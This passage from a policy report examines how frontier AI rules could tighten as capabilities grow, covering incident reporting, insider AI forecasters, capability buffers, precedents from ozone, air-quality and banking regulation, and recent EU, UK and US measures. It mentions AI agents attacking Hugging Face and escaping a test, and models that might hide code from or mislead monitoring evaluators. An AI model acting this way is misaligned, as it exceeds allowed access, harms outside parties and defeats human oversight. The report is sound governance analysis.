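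All these deadlines are short compared with the time it takes to change a law. But they start only when the developer discovers the incident, and most of the incident categories require harm to have occurred. If an incident triggers stricter rules, q, the share of the harm that happens before those rules take effect, can't be zero.

Triggers based on incidents are more useful when small accidents come before large ones. With cyberattacks they probably do, and the attack on Hugging Face was a warning that did fairly little damage. With an engineered pandemic, the first reportable incident might be the catastrophe itself. A duty to report an event that has killed more than 50 people adds little, since legislators would hear about it in the news anyway.

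Governments would learn more from reports of near misses. Arnold and Llerena recommend reporting anything likely to change people's understanding of the risk, such as unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and security failures. Theft of a model or loss of control would count even if nobody was harmed. They accept that broader duties cost more, and suggest that companies send a short notice first and a full account later, or report less urgent events in periodic batches. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, also says that California will need to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

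The information then has to reach people who can act on it. California's summaries are yearly, so even with a perfect definition of an incident, legislators might not learn from them about a near miss in February until the following January.

### Forecasts from inside the companies

A forecast could trigger stricter rules before an ability exists and before anyone is hurt. Jason Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, proposed such a trigger in June. Abaluck, an economist, argues that capability triggers can fire too late, because a model may already have become dangerous in some way that nobody was measuring. The proposal works as follows:

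1. A government agency, or a contractor working for it, builds several forecasting systems on different frontier models. Abaluck calls them evaluators.
2. The evaluators get read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every frontier developer. They run in a secure environment with no outgoing network connection, and release only probabilities and sealed explanations for the regulator.
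3. Each evaluator separately estimates how likely certain disasters are within one, three, six and twelve months if the developer carries on as planned.
4. A rule fixed in advance combines the estimates into one headline figure, for example by taking the highest risk.
5. If this figure passes a set level, frontier development pauses and people carry out a thorough audit.
6. Development resumes once the estimated risk of resuming has fallen and stayed low for a fixed period.

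The questions need to be as precise as the contracts on a betting market. In Abaluck's sample question, evaluators assume that OpenAI makes a future model, GPT-7, generally available to software developers before June 2028 without enhanced biosecurity safeguards. They then estimate the probability that a biological incident kills at least a million people worldwide by June 2029, with access to GPT-7 as a substantial cause.

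The question has to be conditional. If the evaluators simply estimated the chance of a disaster and expected the regulator to step in, they would give a low figure, and the regulator would then see no reason to step in. A conditional forecast avoids this circularity because it covers only the case in which the developer goes ahead without the safeguards.

Abaluck doesn't settle what level of risk should trigger a pause, beyond saying that a 10 percent chance of extinction within a year would demand immediate action. The two-period example suggests much lower thresholds. Strict rules in that example cost 10 per period, so a pause that would entirely prevent a harm of 1,000 is worthwhile once the risk passes 1 percent. For a harm of 10,000, the threshold is 0.1 percent. Evaluators would therefore have to estimate very small probabilities accurately.

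### How accurate the forecasts are

Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened, so lower scores are better. If someone gives an event an 80 percent chance, the score is 0.04 (0.2 squared) if it happens and 0.64 (0.8 squared) if it doesn't.

Abaluck used data from ForecastBench, a public test in which AI models and people forecast real events, and found that the best models' scores kept improving between 2024 and 2025–26. The improvement was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.013). The best models were about as good as the median member of the public but still worse than superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. Abaluck therefore wanted superforecasters to supplement the evaluators until the models caught up.

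On ordinary questions, AI systems caught up with skilled human forecasters within months. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents were probably level with skilled human forecasters on its benchmark, ForecastBench (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question in a summer tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. That lead is statistically indistinguishable from zero, down from about 20 points a year earlier.

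Abaluck's proposal needs conditional forecasts, though, and AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them in about late 2025. In November 2026, the institute's experts were preparing a better test and still thought that AI systems lagged behind the best superforecasters, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026).

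Forecasts have consistently underestimated AI progress. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions in October. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it by less.

| Subject | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, more bullish than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
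| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

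If a company had relied on the task-length forecasts to decide when it would need new safeguards, it would have had eight months less than planned to prepare them. A trigger based on forecasts with the same bias would also fire late.

The forecasts erred in both directions. Todd's own forecast of AI revenue now looks too high, and most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment so far. The chance of a disaster depends on both what models can do and how people and institutions respond, so someone who underestimates AI's abilities might still overestimate the harm.

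Todd's results also offer some support for giving evaluators inside access. The leaders of AI companies made the most accurate forecasts, which were only slightly too optimistic. According to Todd, expecting their six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have worked fairly well. The leaders presumably benefited from seeing unreleased models and research plans, which evaluators would also see. But company leaders also have commercial reasons to predict fast progress, so part of their success may be luck.

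It is harder to check whether anyone is accurate about rare disasters, because an evaluator could underestimate the danger by a factor of three and still have an excellent record. Suppose the true risk is 3 percent and an evaluator puts it at 1 percent. On average, this mistake worsens its Brier score by only 0.02 squared, or 0.0004. In Abaluck's data, the scores of two ordinary models, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, differed by 0.015, more than 30 times as much.

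Abaluck's answer is to test the evaluators on more frequent events, such as release dates, the test scores of unreleased models and security incidents short of disaster. This would show whether inside access helps and which evaluators are bad, though doing well on these tests couldn't prove that an evaluator is right about a pandemic.

A company might also hide information to avoid a pause, so Abaluck proposes audits, heavy fines, loss of permission to train or release models, and criminal liability. Models might hide code from the evaluators or persuade them to give misleading forecasts. To make this harder, the agency would use models from several sources and keep their identities secret from the developers, but it would still be relying on frontier models to monitor frontier models. The system seems worth trying soon as a source of early warnings for human inspectors, but there is much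 less evidence that it could safely decide by itself when development should pause.

### Models that only the company has seen

All these triggers work less well when the public can't use the most dangerous model. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to control them in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely. Some people in the industry want to keep future frontier models internal, while others think training should stop.

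If a company never releases its best model, a rule that applies at release never covers it. Meanwhile, the model could write the company's code, work on its successor, or break out of a test as OpenAI's agents did. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

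Karnofsky's weapons example partly allows for this, because it covers how a company stores a model as well as how it releases one. SB 53 does too, by requiring large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services periodic summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use (Cal OES, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). But if the law doesn't say what an assessment must contain, a company can reduce what it has to report by investigating less. This is why Arnold and Llerena want minimum requirements.

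Abaluck's evaluators would have the best view of internal models, but the questions they answer would have to change. The sample question is about what happens if OpenAI releases a model. Evaluators would also need to estimate the risk if a company kept using a model internally or started its next training run.

People with access to a model may still be unable to understand what it is doing. In December the institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Testers might then overlook a capability, a company might miss an incident, and evaluators might base their forecasts on misleading records.

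A government can use capability, incident and forecast triggers together. Suppose each catches 60 percent of dangers in time. If their failures were unrelated, a law that responded to any one of them would catch about 94 percent. The gain would be smaller in practice because the triggers often depend on the same information from the same company. False alarms would also add up. If each trigger independently gave a false alarm in one year out of ten, the law would face at least one in about 27 percent of years.

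It therefore makes sense to let any single trigger start a minor step, such as an inspection, and to require more evidence before a pause. The emergency orders in the proposed FRONTIER Act tend toward this approach, because they require evidence about what a model does. A forecast alone might not be enough for an order, but the Secretary of Commerce could use it to decide where to look.

| Trigger | What it measures | How early it fires | How it fails |
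|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | What a model can do in tests | Before release, if the developer tests during training and leaves a buffer | Tests miss the ability; the company sets a weak tripwire; the safeguards aren't ready |
| Incident | Harm or a near miss that has already happened | After the first incident, which is early only if small accidents come before large ones | The definition is too narrow; nobody notices or reports the incident; the first incident is a catastrophe |
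| Forecast | The estimated chance of a specified disaster if a developer carries on | Up to a year before the disaster, possibly before the ability exists | AI advances faster than forecast; nobody can check small probabilities; companies or models hide information |

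## How other fields have revised their rules

A trigger achieves little unless somebody changes the rules once it is met. For decades, governments have promised to keep rules under review in fields from air pollution to banking, but they have not always done so.

### A survey of American regulation

In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) looked for US programmes that practise what they call planned adaptation. Such programmes had to commit in advance to re-examining a rule and make a systematic effort to produce new evidence in time for the review.

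There should have been many candidates, because presidents of both parties had told agencies to review their existing rules. In 1992, George H. W. Bush gave every agency 90 days to do so and report back. McCray and colleagues found 11 possible cases in a summary of the reports from nearly 40 agencies. They collected 12 more by asking lawyers and officials, and added nine government-wide schemes, for a total of 32.

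Only five of the 32 qualified. The researchers ruled out more than half early, because they couldn't confirm that anyone had carried them out or because no substantive changes were involved. These included six promises to review rules every two, three or five years. Some of the remaining agencies had changed rules without gathering evidence, and others had gathered evidence without changing rules. The federal highway safety agency, for example, published a series of studies on how well its rules worked, but its staff knew of no case where it had used one to adjust a rule.

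The five programmes set air-quality standards, investigate transport accidents, monitor drugs after approval, and update nutrition standards for people and for animals. They had two main things in common. The pressure to adapt came from outside the regulator, often from Congress. And each programme separated the people who assessed the evidence from those who decided on the rule.

Accident investigation may be the most useful of the five for AI. The National Transportation Safety Board was once part of the Department of Transportation. After some DC-10 cargo doors failed in flight in 1974, critics charged that the manufacturer, the aviation regulator and the White House had resisted the board's advice about the doors. Congress made the board independent the following year. It investigates every civil aviation accident and also studies near misses. It can't change rules itself, but the authorities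 have carried out more than 80 percent of its more than 10,000 recommendations. No AI investigator has comparable standing. Even the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack worked within limits they had agreed with OpenAI.

McCray and colleagues suggest several reasons why planned adaptation is rare. Agencies have little money for re-examining old rules and worry about looking weak if they change their minds. Companies may prefer a stable but poor rule to a better one that keeps changing, and campaign groups may fear losing a second fight. The researchers also found that a scheduled review gives scientists and their funders a reason to collect evidence, since hardly anyone pays for research on a question the government has closed.

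The survey was informal and covered only the United States, so five out of 32 isn't a precise success rate. If anything, it is too high, because the 32 were the examples people could find or remember. A review clause in an AI law may therefore not lead to a serious review.

### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol, which governments signed in September 1987, limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Under the original terms, developed countries had to halve their use of CFCs by 1998. In 1990 they agreed to stop altogether by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Amendments to the Montreal Protocol*.

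The 1987 *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* made its limits fairly easy to revise. Article 6 requires member countries to reassess them at least every four years, using reports from panels of scientific, environmental, technical and economic experts. Members can then adjust the limits on any chemical the treaty already covers. They try to reach consensus, but a two-thirds vote is enough if it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The decision binds every member, even those that voted against it, without ratification by national parliaments, and normally takes effect six months after the official notice.

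Adding a new chemical is harder because it requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The European Commission's powers over AI are nearly the reverse, since they mostly affect which systems the AI Act covers.

Countries must receive a proposed adjustment to the Montreal Protocol at least six months before the meeting that votes on it. They agreed the first adjustments on 29 June 1990, and these took effect on 7 March 1991, according to a compendium of treaties by the Marine Mammal Commission, a US government agency. The procedure therefore took at least 14 months. The 1990 text also committed the countries to another review in 1992 "with the objective of accelerating the reduction schedule", so they had decided in advance which way the next change should go. *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol*, a list by the UN Environment Programme, shows that countries have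 used the procedure at seven meetings, most recently in 2018. Nearly all the changes made the rules stricter.

Regulating CFCs was easier because a small number of companies made most of them and were able to develop substitutes. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, gave developing countries an extra ten years to meet some of the limits, and set up a fund to cover their additional costs. These terms reduced the fear that rivals would gain from one country's restraint. The same fear is a large part of the argument against strict AI rules.

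Even here, the rules came too late to prevent all the harm. CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, and scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 level only around 2040 over much of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica.

### Air-quality standards

In 1977 Congress told EPA to review its standards for six common air pollutants every five years. EPA's researchers summarise the science on a pollutant, an outside committee of scientists checks the summary, and the head of the agency decides whether to change the standard. McCray and colleagues thought this was probably the most fully developed programme of planned adaptation in the country.

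Revision has worked best for particulate matter, or soot. Regulators first measured all airborne particles together. When studies linked the smaller ones most strongly to illness, EPA switched to particles under 10 micrometres across and later added a limit for those under 2.5. Congress also paid for a ten-year research programme to prepare for the coming reviews. By estimates that McCray and colleagues cite, clean air rules accounted for about three quarters of the measured benefits of all US regulation, and particulates for 90 percent of that. AI regulators may similarly need to switch from training compute to a measure that tracks danger better.

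But the reviews are often late. Jenner & Block's *NAAQS* (2026), a law firm's account of the national ambient air quality standards, shows that reviews of five of the six standards were overdue in April 2026. EPA last reviewed the carbon monoxide standard in 2011, so the next review was about ten years late. The most recent review of each of the five standards had left it unchanged.

A court can order an agency to carry out a review, but it can't make the agency adopt stricter rules. Environmental groups used to sue EPA when it missed a review deadline, but they have stopped since President Trump returned to office because they expect that a review would go against them.

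The assessors' independence has also proved fragile. In 2018 the EPA disbanded a specialist scientific panel that had advised its staff during reviews, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Ozone and Particulate Matter Air Standards* (2020). Two years later, the agency kept its main limit for fine particles at 12 micrograms per cubic metre.

Under President Biden, EPA cut the limit on fine particulate matter to 9 micrograms per cubic meter in February 2024, without waiting for the next scheduled review. After the change of government, the agency asked an appeals court to strike down its own rule. The court refused in June 2026. Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard* explains that this prevented EPA from dropping the standard without following the usual procedure for changing a rule. The following month,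 another court ruled that EPA had broken the law by failing to put the standard into effect. The agency now has until early 2027 to name the areas that violate the standard, Silva (2026) reported in *EPA violated key soot standard in Clean Air Act, court rules*. States may therefore not learn where they have to clean up the air until three years after EPA tightened the limit.

In August 2026, 25 states and several business groups asked the Supreme Court to take the case, as one of those groups announced in *U.S. Chamber Urges Supreme Court Review of EPA's Air Rule* (2026). The Kentucky Attorney General's petition argues that the law allows a new standard only after a "thorough review", and that EPA had looked at just a few studies. This is a reasonable worry about early revisions, since an agency in a hurry can choose only the evidence that supports its decision. But if the court agreed,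 EPA would find it harder to act on new science between scheduled reviews. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *PM2.5 NAAQS Quick Take* (2026) sees the June ruling as confirming EPA's power to do so.

A government that adopts strict AI rules through an agency could expect its successor to abandon them. Slow procedures would delay the rules but also make them harder to abandon.

### Genetic engineering

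The rules for recombinant DNA research went from strict to loose. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another, and some feared that a bacterium carrying a toxin or a cancer gene might escape from a laboratory. In 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg called for a pause on certain experiments. The next year, at a conference at Asilomar, California, scientists agreed on terms for resuming most of them.

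In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research in the United States, issued guidelines that banned a few kinds of experiment and assigned the others to four levels of physical containment. For riskier work, researchers also had to use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory.

The evidence that followed was mostly reassuring. The standard laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli* turned out to be poor at colonising the human gut, and NIH relaxed the guidelines in December 1978, two and a half years after issuing them. In 1979 researchers reported that DNA from a mouse tumour virus was far less infectious inside bacteria than the virus itself. NIH loosened the guidelines further, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only basic precautions or were exempt.

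NIH could move this quickly because the guidelines were a condition of its grants. Congress considered several bills in 1977 that would have put rules for this research into law, but passed none of them. If it had passed one, scientists would probably have waited longer for the rules to be loosened. The drawback of relying on grant conditions was that they didn't bind companies that used their own money.

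This case is good evidence that strict rules can be loosened later. It also supports starting with strict AI rules, because scientists could study the danger inside sealed laboratories without releasing anything. But the scientists doing the research were the ones who wanted looser rules, and their colleagues held many of the seats on the committee that advised NIH. A government that wanted to tighten AI rules would instead face opposition from many of the best-informed people in the industry.

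### The bank buffer

Banks have to fund part of their lending with their shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers fail to repay. After the 2008 financial crisis, the international banking standards known as Basel III added a countercyclical buffer. When lending grows unusually fast, a national authority can make banks hold extra capital, normally up to 2.5 percent of their assets weighted by risk. In a crisis, the authority can release the buffer so that banks can absorb losses and keep lending.

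The usual guide is the credit-to-GDP gap, which measures how far private debt, as a share of the economy, has risen above its long-run trend. The suggested buffer is zero until the gap reaches 2 percentage points, then rises steadily to 2.5 percent at a gap of 10 points. The authority doesn't have to follow the guide. Banks usually get up to a year to meet an increase, but a cut takes effect at once.

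In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the Bank of England cut its countercyclical capital buffer from 1 percent to zero. The buffer didn't reach 2 percent until July 2023. The US Federal Reserve adopted a policy for using its buffer in 2016, then left it at zero for the rest of the pre-pandemic expansion. Both had a clear legal power and a published measure, but these didn't make raising the buffer as easy as cutting it.

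### A buffer for frontier AI

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026), a paper from July, proposes a version of the buffer for AI models that companies use internally. A company would have to do more testing, isolate the model from networks, submit to independent audits or delay wider use, rather than hold more capital. Mehta would start with a voluntary pilot and hopes legislators would later make the scheme compulsory.

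Each model would receive three scores:

- Effective compute at risk is the model's training compute multiplied by two numbers between 0 and 1. One represents its autonomy and the other its reach, meaning how many users and other systems it could affect.
- Cumulative red-team hours are the hours that experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave. An hour counts for more if the expert is independent and has full access.
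- The alignment robustness score, also between 0 and 1, measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

Mehta illustrates this with an imaginary research agent trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. Its autonomy score is 0.70 and its reach score is 0.15, so its compute at risk is about 3.2 × 10^25. But the company has disclosed only some of what the agent can do, so the regulator uses the top of the plausible range for each score, 0.85 and 0.25. This raises the compute at risk to 6.4 × 10^25, which puts the agent in the strictest tier. The rule gives companies a reason to disclose more, and a regulator could adopt it without the rest of the proposal.

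Testers have spent 1,680 hours on the agent, but most of them work for the company, and the weighted total is only 588. The strictest tier requires 1,000. Each hour worked by outside testers of the kind in Mehta's example counts as 0.49 weighted hours, so a team of ten could make up the difference in about two weeks. A poor robustness score might take much longer to improve, since the company would have to change the model.

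The part most like the bank buffer is a "capability surge index". It would track how fast compute at risk is growing across the leading companies, their models' progress on standard tests, and any dangerous abilities that have crossed a preset threshold. Requirements would tighten during a surge and relax when progress slowed. A public coordinator would make the final decision but would have to explain it with reference to the index.

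Fast growth in lending is itself a warning sign of a banking crisis, but the danger from AI depends mainly on what models can do, regardless of how quickly they improved. The index would therefore fall if progress stopped just after models had become able to help amateurs build weapons, even though the danger would remain. Mehta's requirements for individual models would still apply, so the index could safely add to them but shouldn't reduce them. Mehta has a political reason for wanting some relaxation, since rules are more likely to survive a change of government if they visibly ease in calm periods.

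Another problem is that the autonomy and reach scores compare each model with the current frontier. If the best systems became twice as autonomous, the agent's autonomy score would fall from 0.70 to 0.35, which would halve its compute at risk even though it would be as dangerous as before. The leading model would always score close to 1, so an industry-wide jump in autonomy would barely show up in the main part of the index. The regulator would have to rely on the test results to notice it.

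Mehta acknowledges several limits to the comparison with banking. Auditors can check a bank's accounts and markets constantly reassess its health, but AI companies have no equivalent for capability or safety. AI also changes within weeks or months, while credit cycles last for years. If the buffers fail, a central bank can lend to the banking system, but nobody could do anything comparable about a dangerous AI system that had already spread. Bank capital also absorbs losses whatever caused them, while the buffers for AI, testing and isolation, only make an accident less likely.

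Companies might also manipulate their scores, as banks have done with their estimates of risk. The latest version of Basel III limits this by setting a floor on a bank's risk-weighted assets at 72.5 percent of the standard calculation, even if the bank's own estimate is lower. Mehta suggests standard scoring tables and outside audits for AI. The scores are still untested estimates, so they could give regulators false confidence. The pilot would be worth running to find out whether different assessors give the same model similar scores.

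### What AI has and lacks

The ozone treaty, the air-quality programme and the bank buffer each have an agreed measure, and the genetic engineering guidelines had agreed classes of experiment. In all four fields, somebody could change the rules without a new law. Independent assessment was strong for ozone, usually strong for air pollution, and weaker in the other two fields.

| Field | Agreed measure | Independent assessor | Who can tighten without a new law |
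|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Amount of each chemical, weighted by the damage it does | Expert panels | Member countries, by vote |
| Air quality | Concentration of each pollutant | Outside science committee | EPA |
| Genetic engineering | Type of experiment and level of containment | Partly; many advisers worked in the field | NIH, for research it funded |
| Bank buffer | Credit-to-GDP gap, as a guide | Partly; the same authority often assesses and decides | National authority |
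| AI in the EU | Training compute | Partly; a scientific panel can send alerts | Commission, mostly over what the law covers |
| AI in California | Training compute and revenue | No; a state department advises | Nobody |
| AI in the UK | None in law | AI Security Institute, without a legal right of access | Nobody, for frontier models as such |

AI is closest to having the assessors. Britain, the United States and the EU all employ experts who can evaluate frontier models, though they often depend on companies for access. Mehta points out that the American body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has no power to demand incident reports. The measure is further off. Officials can count training compute, but it is a poor guide to danger, and they don't yet agree on a test of capability that could replace it. EPA's experience with soot suggests that they shouldn't wait for a perfect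 measure, as long as the law lets them change the one they use.

Having all three features isn't enough, since EPA has them and was still behind on five of its six reviews. It also had a statutory deadline and opponents who could take it to court, which kept the 2024 standard in place but couldn't produce a new one. The ozone treaty had two further advantages. Most of its members wanted stricter limits, and the companies had other products to sell, whereas AI companies have no obvious substitute for their most capable models.

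Speed is a problem even if earlier technologies are a fair comparison for AI. The ozone procedure needed at least 14 months to make a stricter limit binding, and banks can get a year to meet a higher buffer. In the two-period example, a government that starts with light rules must act before a fifth of the harm is done. A 14-month delay would meet that condition only if the full harm took nearly six years or longer to build up. The emergency orders in the proposed FRONTIER Act would be much faster but temporary, and the government would need a slower procedure to replace them with a lasting rule.

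## Whether AI rules have tightened as capabilities grew, 2023 to 2026

Between 2023 and 2026, the best AI models went from answering questions in a chat window to carrying out cyberattacks, so governments that had promised to revisit their rules had good reason to do so. Some passed stricter rules, while others postponed or cancelled existing ones. The first company to publish if-then commitments withdrew its most demanding one.

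### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, had no place for general-purpose models, and Schrepel credits the release of ChatGPT with making legislators fix this. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, dates the change earlier. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that pressed for these rules, and gives this sequence:

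- In August 2021, the institute and others warned in a public consultation that the draft didn't deal with general-purpose AI.
- In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, suggested that such AI might need separate treatment. France took this further in 2022.
- In late 2022, around the time ChatGPT came out, the member states agreed that providers of general-purpose systems should have some duties.
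- In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed a tiered set of rules for foundation models.
- In December 2023 Parliament and the Council agreed on the final version, with basic duties for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for models with systemic risk.

So people had found the gap more than a year before ChatGPT's release, although the tiered rules came only after it. Uuk accepts that ChatGPT made the problem "politically impossible to ignore". That is compatible with Schrepel's view, and it suggests that expert warnings may not be enough until the public can see what the experts mean.

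This is the clearest case of AI rules tightening in response to better AI, but legislators tightened them before the Act was finished, and were slow to bring the new rules into force. The duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, 44 months after ChatGPT came out. Under the one-fifth limit from the two-period example, a delay that long would be acceptable only for a harm that took more than 18 years to build up. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

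### The EU's delay for high-risk systems

But the amending law delayed the duties for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers. Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, and the law moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products such as machinery, it moved the start from August 2027 to August 2028.

Accounts of when the EU adopted this law differ because it passed in stages. Parliament approved the text on 16 June 2026 (European Parliament, 2026), but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026) is dated 8 July. The EU published it on 24 July, and it took effect on 27 July (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026), six days before the original duties would have begun.

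The main practical reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, for example, and a standard specifies what an engineer should measure to show that a system is. A company that follows an official standard can presume it complies with the law. The Commission had asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to finish the standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. Without the standards, companies would have had to work out for themselves what the duties meant, which would have been hardest for small companies.

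This was a reasonable argument for some delay. But the rules became looser because the people preparing them were late, and nobody had shown that hiring software was safer than legislators had thought. Other laws that leave the detail to later documents have the same weakness. A government that passed strict AI rules in an emergency could face the same choice between vague duties and a long wait if the meaning of those rules depended on standards that didn't exist yet.

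Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the delay from the opposite side. Raposo thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the legislator should have fixed this, but "only bought (itself) more time". Critics and supporters of strict rules can therefore both say that the EU missed a chance to learn something.

However, the law left the timetable for general-purpose models alone and added the two bans on abusive sexual images, so it wasn't a general retreat. Legislators tightened the rules for a harm that was already visible while easing them for harms the Act was supposed to prevent.

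### Enforcement in the EU since August 2026

The Commission can now demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them, require developers to reduce risks and take models off the EU market. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and says a company can be fined just for refusing an information request. The powers apply to any company, wherever it is based, that offers a model in the EU.

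By late November the Commission had used the mildest of them, asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

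This was a few months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which is quick by the standards of EU law. The Commission also had a legal basis for its questions, which California's officials lacked when they decided that the attack didn't require a report. But the EU's strictest duties still rely on developers' own declarations. In an open letter to EU leaders, several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell asked the Commission to build the capacity to check these declarations, such as those on computing power and test results. They also asked it to follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market.

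It is too early to call the Commission timid, since regulators normally ask questions before they punish anyone. The AI Office had more than 125 employees in July, and its scientific panel has 60 independent experts. An unsatisfactory answer from a company would be a better test of the Act.

### Britain's promises

The Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 election manifesto. In the King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's plans, it said it would seek to legislate. By January 2026 no bill had appeared. A speaker in a House of Lords debate, recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026), complained that the government had "stalled" and that companies didn't know whether to prepare for heavy regulation or none. Promising to tighten rules without saying when or how makes it harder for companies to plan, even those that dislike regulation.

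Two parliamentary committees grew impatient in the autumn. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights called the legal position "patchy and confused" in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). Many regulators each deal with some of AI's harms, but none coordinates the others, and large developers can pass legal liability on to the smaller organisations that use their systems. The committee wanted immediate action. It was mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and redress, which existing law was supposed to handle.

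The other committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, looked at frontier models. It opened its inquiry in October after a week of whistleblower testimony, resignations by safety experts and warnings from security officials (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). It heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, then put their evidence to current representatives of four large developers. Its report, *Guardrails for growth*, came out five weeks later, on 18 November, and lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, which fall into four groups.

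| Subject | What the committee found missing or too weak |
|---|---|
| Goals | Definitions of unacceptable harm and of how much risk is acceptable |
| Information | Legal access to models; independent checks of companies' safety claims; evidence of safety before release; compulsory incident reports; protection for whistleblowers |
| Control | Controls on training, containment and internal use; a power to restrict or halt deployment; safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse |
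| Redress | Liability, and remedies for people who suffer harm |

Half of the gaps concern information, and a government that wants to wait for evidence needs to close those first, whatever it later decides about stricter rules. The missing definitions matter too, because without them Britain has no trigger for stricter rules, so ministers can say at any level of risk that it is too early to act.

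Britain has the AI Security Institute, which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praises as a world leader in testing models. But the institute has no guarantee of seeing a model before release or hearing about an incident. If it thinks a model is dangerous and the company disagrees, the company decides. The committee recommends a combination of targeted rules, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention.

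A formal reply would normally take about two months. The nearest thing so far is a BBC interview on 6 December with Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) reports that Reynolds said it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away. He opposed legally requiring independent tests before release, and said that Britain could lose access to frontier models if it acted alone. *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026) adds that officials fear the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American systems if a new regulator is created.

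The fear is understandable, because American and Chinese companies build most of the best models and Britain is a modest part of their market. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all signed the EU's code of practice, but the EU has far more customers. On the other hand, if a company would withdraw access as soon as Parliament made it compulsory, the institute's present access is not very secure either. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms on which companies sell AI in Britain.

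Reynolds's position is also hard to reconcile with the inspection and testing powers that the government itself proposed in October, unless officials may test a model when they choose but no company has to wait for a test before releasing one. That would tighten the rules, though by less than Labour promised.

Britain's reason for waiting to legislate has changed since 2023. Rishi Sunak's government said it didn't yet understand the technology well enough to write good laws, and better evidence could have overcome that objection. Reynolds's objection is that Britain lacks the power to act alone. More evidence of danger wouldn't give Britain that power, so a promise to legislate when the evidence warrants it no longer means very much. An international agreement might overcome Reynolds's objection, and the committee wants Britain to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek one.

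### The United States cancels one order and signs another

In October 2023, 11 months after ChatGPT's release, President Biden imposed the first federal duty on frontier developers. His order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets presidents direct private industry for national security. Companies that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the government about the training, how they protected the model's parameters, and how the model performed in safety tests, but they didn't need permission to release it.

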